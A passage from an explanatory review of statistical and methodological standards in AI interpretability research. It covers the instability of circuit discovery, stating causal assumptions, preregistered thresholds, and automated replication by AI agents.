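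The rows of the table are not fully comparable because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for one of their three tasks, matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. Circuits for this task had errors of about 75 percent in the one model for which the paper's main text gives separate results, so leaving the task out could explain much of the lower error for paraphrases.

Changing the settings could matter more than changing the data. In the chat version of Llama, one choice of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections for the task of completing a year with a later one, and another gave a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their errors were almost identical, at 19 and 20 percent. Someone who saw only one of these circuits could not tell how much it depended on the settings.

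Many of the unstable circuits also performed poorly. In the same model, circuits for the indirect-object task had between 3 and 12 connections, and most had an error of 69 percent whatever their size, which suggests that they contributed very little. Instability is less surprising when none of the circuits works. The results are therefore a serious problem for unchecked automatic searches, but weaker evidence against a circuit that researchers have tested in detail.

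Méloux and colleagues also measured the effect of each connection exactly in GPT-2 small, without the gradient shortcut. The effects still varied between prompts, typically with a standard deviation of about half the average, whereas with the shortcut it often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty tenfold, but if many connections score near the cutoff, even a small uncertainty can change which ones make it into the circuit. The researchers acknowledge that circuits might have a stable core even if their less important connections keep changing.

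Some of the instability comes from the estimate itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, improved one of the methods that Méloux and colleagues had tested. That method moves the input in $K$ small steps from an altered prompt to the real one and records the gradient $g_k$ at each step. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation $a$. The new method multiplies each gradient by the change during that step:

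$$\text{old} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{new} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Suppose the activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps, when the gradient is 10, and rises to 1 during the second, when the gradient is 0. Its score should be 0, because it changed only when the output was insensitive to it. The new method gives 0, but the old one gives 5. In tests on resampled data, circuits from the new method overlapped at least as much as those from the old one.

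Even with a better estimate, circuits differed across differently worded prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts about verbs and subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no connections with circuits from the other. Méloux and colleagues had not tried paraphrases on this task, which may partly explain why paraphrasing looked so harmless in their results. Wu and colleagues also saw differences between templates on the other tasks, and doubt that researchers can find one circuit that covers every way of expressing a task.

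Resampling shows whether a circuit depends on which examples happened to be in the dataset. It would not have revealed that the indirect-object circuit lacks connections the model uses when the recipient's name appears twice, because none of the original prompts repeats that name. A method can also give stable results while making the same mistake on every sample.

### Stating the assumptions

Some wrong conclusions come from unstated assumptions. Lin and Liu propose a rule modelled on econometrics, where authors who make a causal claim normally state what must be true for their data to support it. Interpretability papers would have to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. They would also have to test at least one assumption or explore what happens if it is wrong, and explain how the conclusions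 would change.

Lin and Liu summarise their argument as "Validation is not identification". For example, a researcher who patches an activation and sees the predicted change in the output has validated the patch. To conclude that the model normally uses this pathway, the researcher must also assume that the patch did not activate a pathway that is usually dormant. A larger effect does not make this assumption more likely to hold, as Makelov's two-dimensional example showed.

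They audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three more did so partially. The two that did distinguish them were both critiques of existing methods. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated section.

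This is weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu didn't choose the ten papers at random, and only one person coded them. The coder recorded no test that could have falsified the indirect-object circuit, although its discoverers had tested its completeness and reported a large gap. For the 30 papers, two coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 abstracts is almost no evidence about what the full papers contain.

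The coders also disagreed about how well the papers disclosed their assumptions. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. They agreed on 57 percent of the papers, when chance alone would have given about 42 percent, so $\kappa$ was only 0.26. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could have the same effect. They say openly that the audits can't estimate how common the problem is, and that their argument doesn't depend on the counts.

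The argument is convincing without them. A list of assumptions gives reviewers something specific to question and takes little effort to write. But authors can list only the assumptions they have noticed. Lin and Liu show how their rule would apply to the indirect-object study, and they include the assumption that patching does not activate parallel circuits. That assumption is much easier to name now that Makelov and colleagues have shown how it can fail. Authors could also copy a standard list into every paper without thinking. Lin and Liu anticipate this and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate.

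### Fixing the threshold in advance

Lee and colleagues ask for interpretability claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and tie each property to a practical use. An engineer repairing a known fault needs a claim about its cause that an experiment could refute, or the repair may target the wrong part. An auditor who suspects that a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons needs a method that finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and on other data. A developer trying to anticipate a model's failures needs an explanation that predicts errors on untested inputs.

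Researchers partly met the demand for prediction by using the indirect-object circuit to predict that the model would make more errors when both names appeared twice. But they had not said how large an increase would count as a success.

Psychologists faced similar problems when many published findings failed to replicate. One of their reforms was preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried something similar on a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which he trained to track nested brackets. He set four numerical thresholds before the analysis. His description of the network had to match its behaviour and its weights closely, and predict the effects of patching and of ablating components with a correlation above 0.99.

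The description passed three of the four tests, but McCann says that these passes were trivial. He had planned to write the description by hand, but instead built it from the network's own trained weights, so it was bound to match them. He had also planned to predict the effects of patching from a single gradient, but the predictions were poor, and for three of five networks they correlated negatively with the real effects. He replaced them with a calculation that is mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effect, apart from rounding. The description failed the only test it could really have failed, the comparison with the network's behaviour, where the difference was 1.74 times the permitted maximum.

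Fixing a threshold in advance therefore doesn't help much if the researcher can later change what is being compared with it. But the thresholds made the one real failure hard to explain away. They also helped when McCann applied the description to networks trained from other random seeds, which could not pass trivially. The correlations there were 0.52 to 0.69, far below 0.99, which led him to investigate how the networks' activations differed.

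Thresholds set in advance would have helped most in the dispute over SAE probes, where Smith and colleagues lost confidence in their test only after the SAEs had done badly on it. But a threshold could not have shown whether the test was good.

### Automated replication

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code, and AI agents might do it for them. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluator that reads an interpretability project, runs its code, repeats the experiments and tests the findings on new data or another model. They tried it on 30 projects, ten written by people and 20 produced by AI agents. Ten of the AI-produced projects replicated published work, and the other ten answered open questions.

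More than 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Many were practical problems, such as missing packages or code that no longer matched the software it relied on. These make a result harder to check, but they don't make it false. Some failures were more serious. In one AI-generated project, a reported correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 when the evaluator repeated the experiment, because the original analysis had used only some of the examples.

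Human experts working through the same checklist found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of them and 51 more. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' more than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for versions that could not run code. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one human checker.

The headline figure also has a multiple-comparisons problem. Bai and colleagues ran the evaluator three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each run wrongly fails a sound project on 5 percent of checks, and that there are ten checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false failure in 30 attempts is

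$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

Real errors are probably not independent, and the experts' own list shows that many of the failures were genuine. But the share of projects with at least one failure is a poor measure of the projects' reliability.

Rerunning the original code repeats any mistake in the experiment's design. An evaluator could have noticed that the comparison of pooled SAE probes reported an inconsistent number of datasets. But rerunning max-pooled SAE probes against last-token baselines would have reproduced the SAE probes' misleading advantage.

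Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tried a more demanding kind of replication. They gave AI agents the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers but not the papers or their code, so the agents had to design their own experiments and were less likely to repeat mistakes in the original designs. Human experts scored the best system between 83 and 92 percent on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis.

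Those percentages measure the quality of the experiments, not the share of claims that held up. The analysis rating also depends partly on whether the interpretation agrees with the original paper or plausibly explains why it disagrees. The number of the 16 claims that held up would be more useful for judging the field, but it would also be hard to interpret, since a failed replication could be the agent's fault.

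### Would stricter rules slow discovery?

Defenders of case studies argue that a young field has to find interesting things before it can measure them, and that formal rules could discourage researchers from looking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts part of this argument. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, but proposes that authors testing a hypothesis state their null models, uncertainty and scope.

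The extra work is often small. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no new training, and researchers can resample saved activations. Retraining an SAE on several randomized copies of a large model takes far more compute. Researchers can also explore freely on half of the prompts, write down a hypothesis, and test it once on the other half. The weakness of the exemption for exploratory work is that researchers can call a paper exploratory and still claim in its abstract that a method works.

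Others argue that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper responds that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and control tasks for probes, were themselves statistical remedies that researchers invented case by case. It adds that benchmarks used to judge interpretability by its practical usefulness need controls too. For example, the frozen SAE that had failed to train still scored close to 0.5 on causal editing.

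None of these standards can establish whether researchers are asking the right question. With more random seeds and corrected p-values, researchers would have measured more precisely how well SAE latents bring an unrelated subject into a chatbot's answers, but they would not have settled whether a safety researcher should care. To settle that, researchers need to argue about what the method is for, which they can do before they run the experiment.
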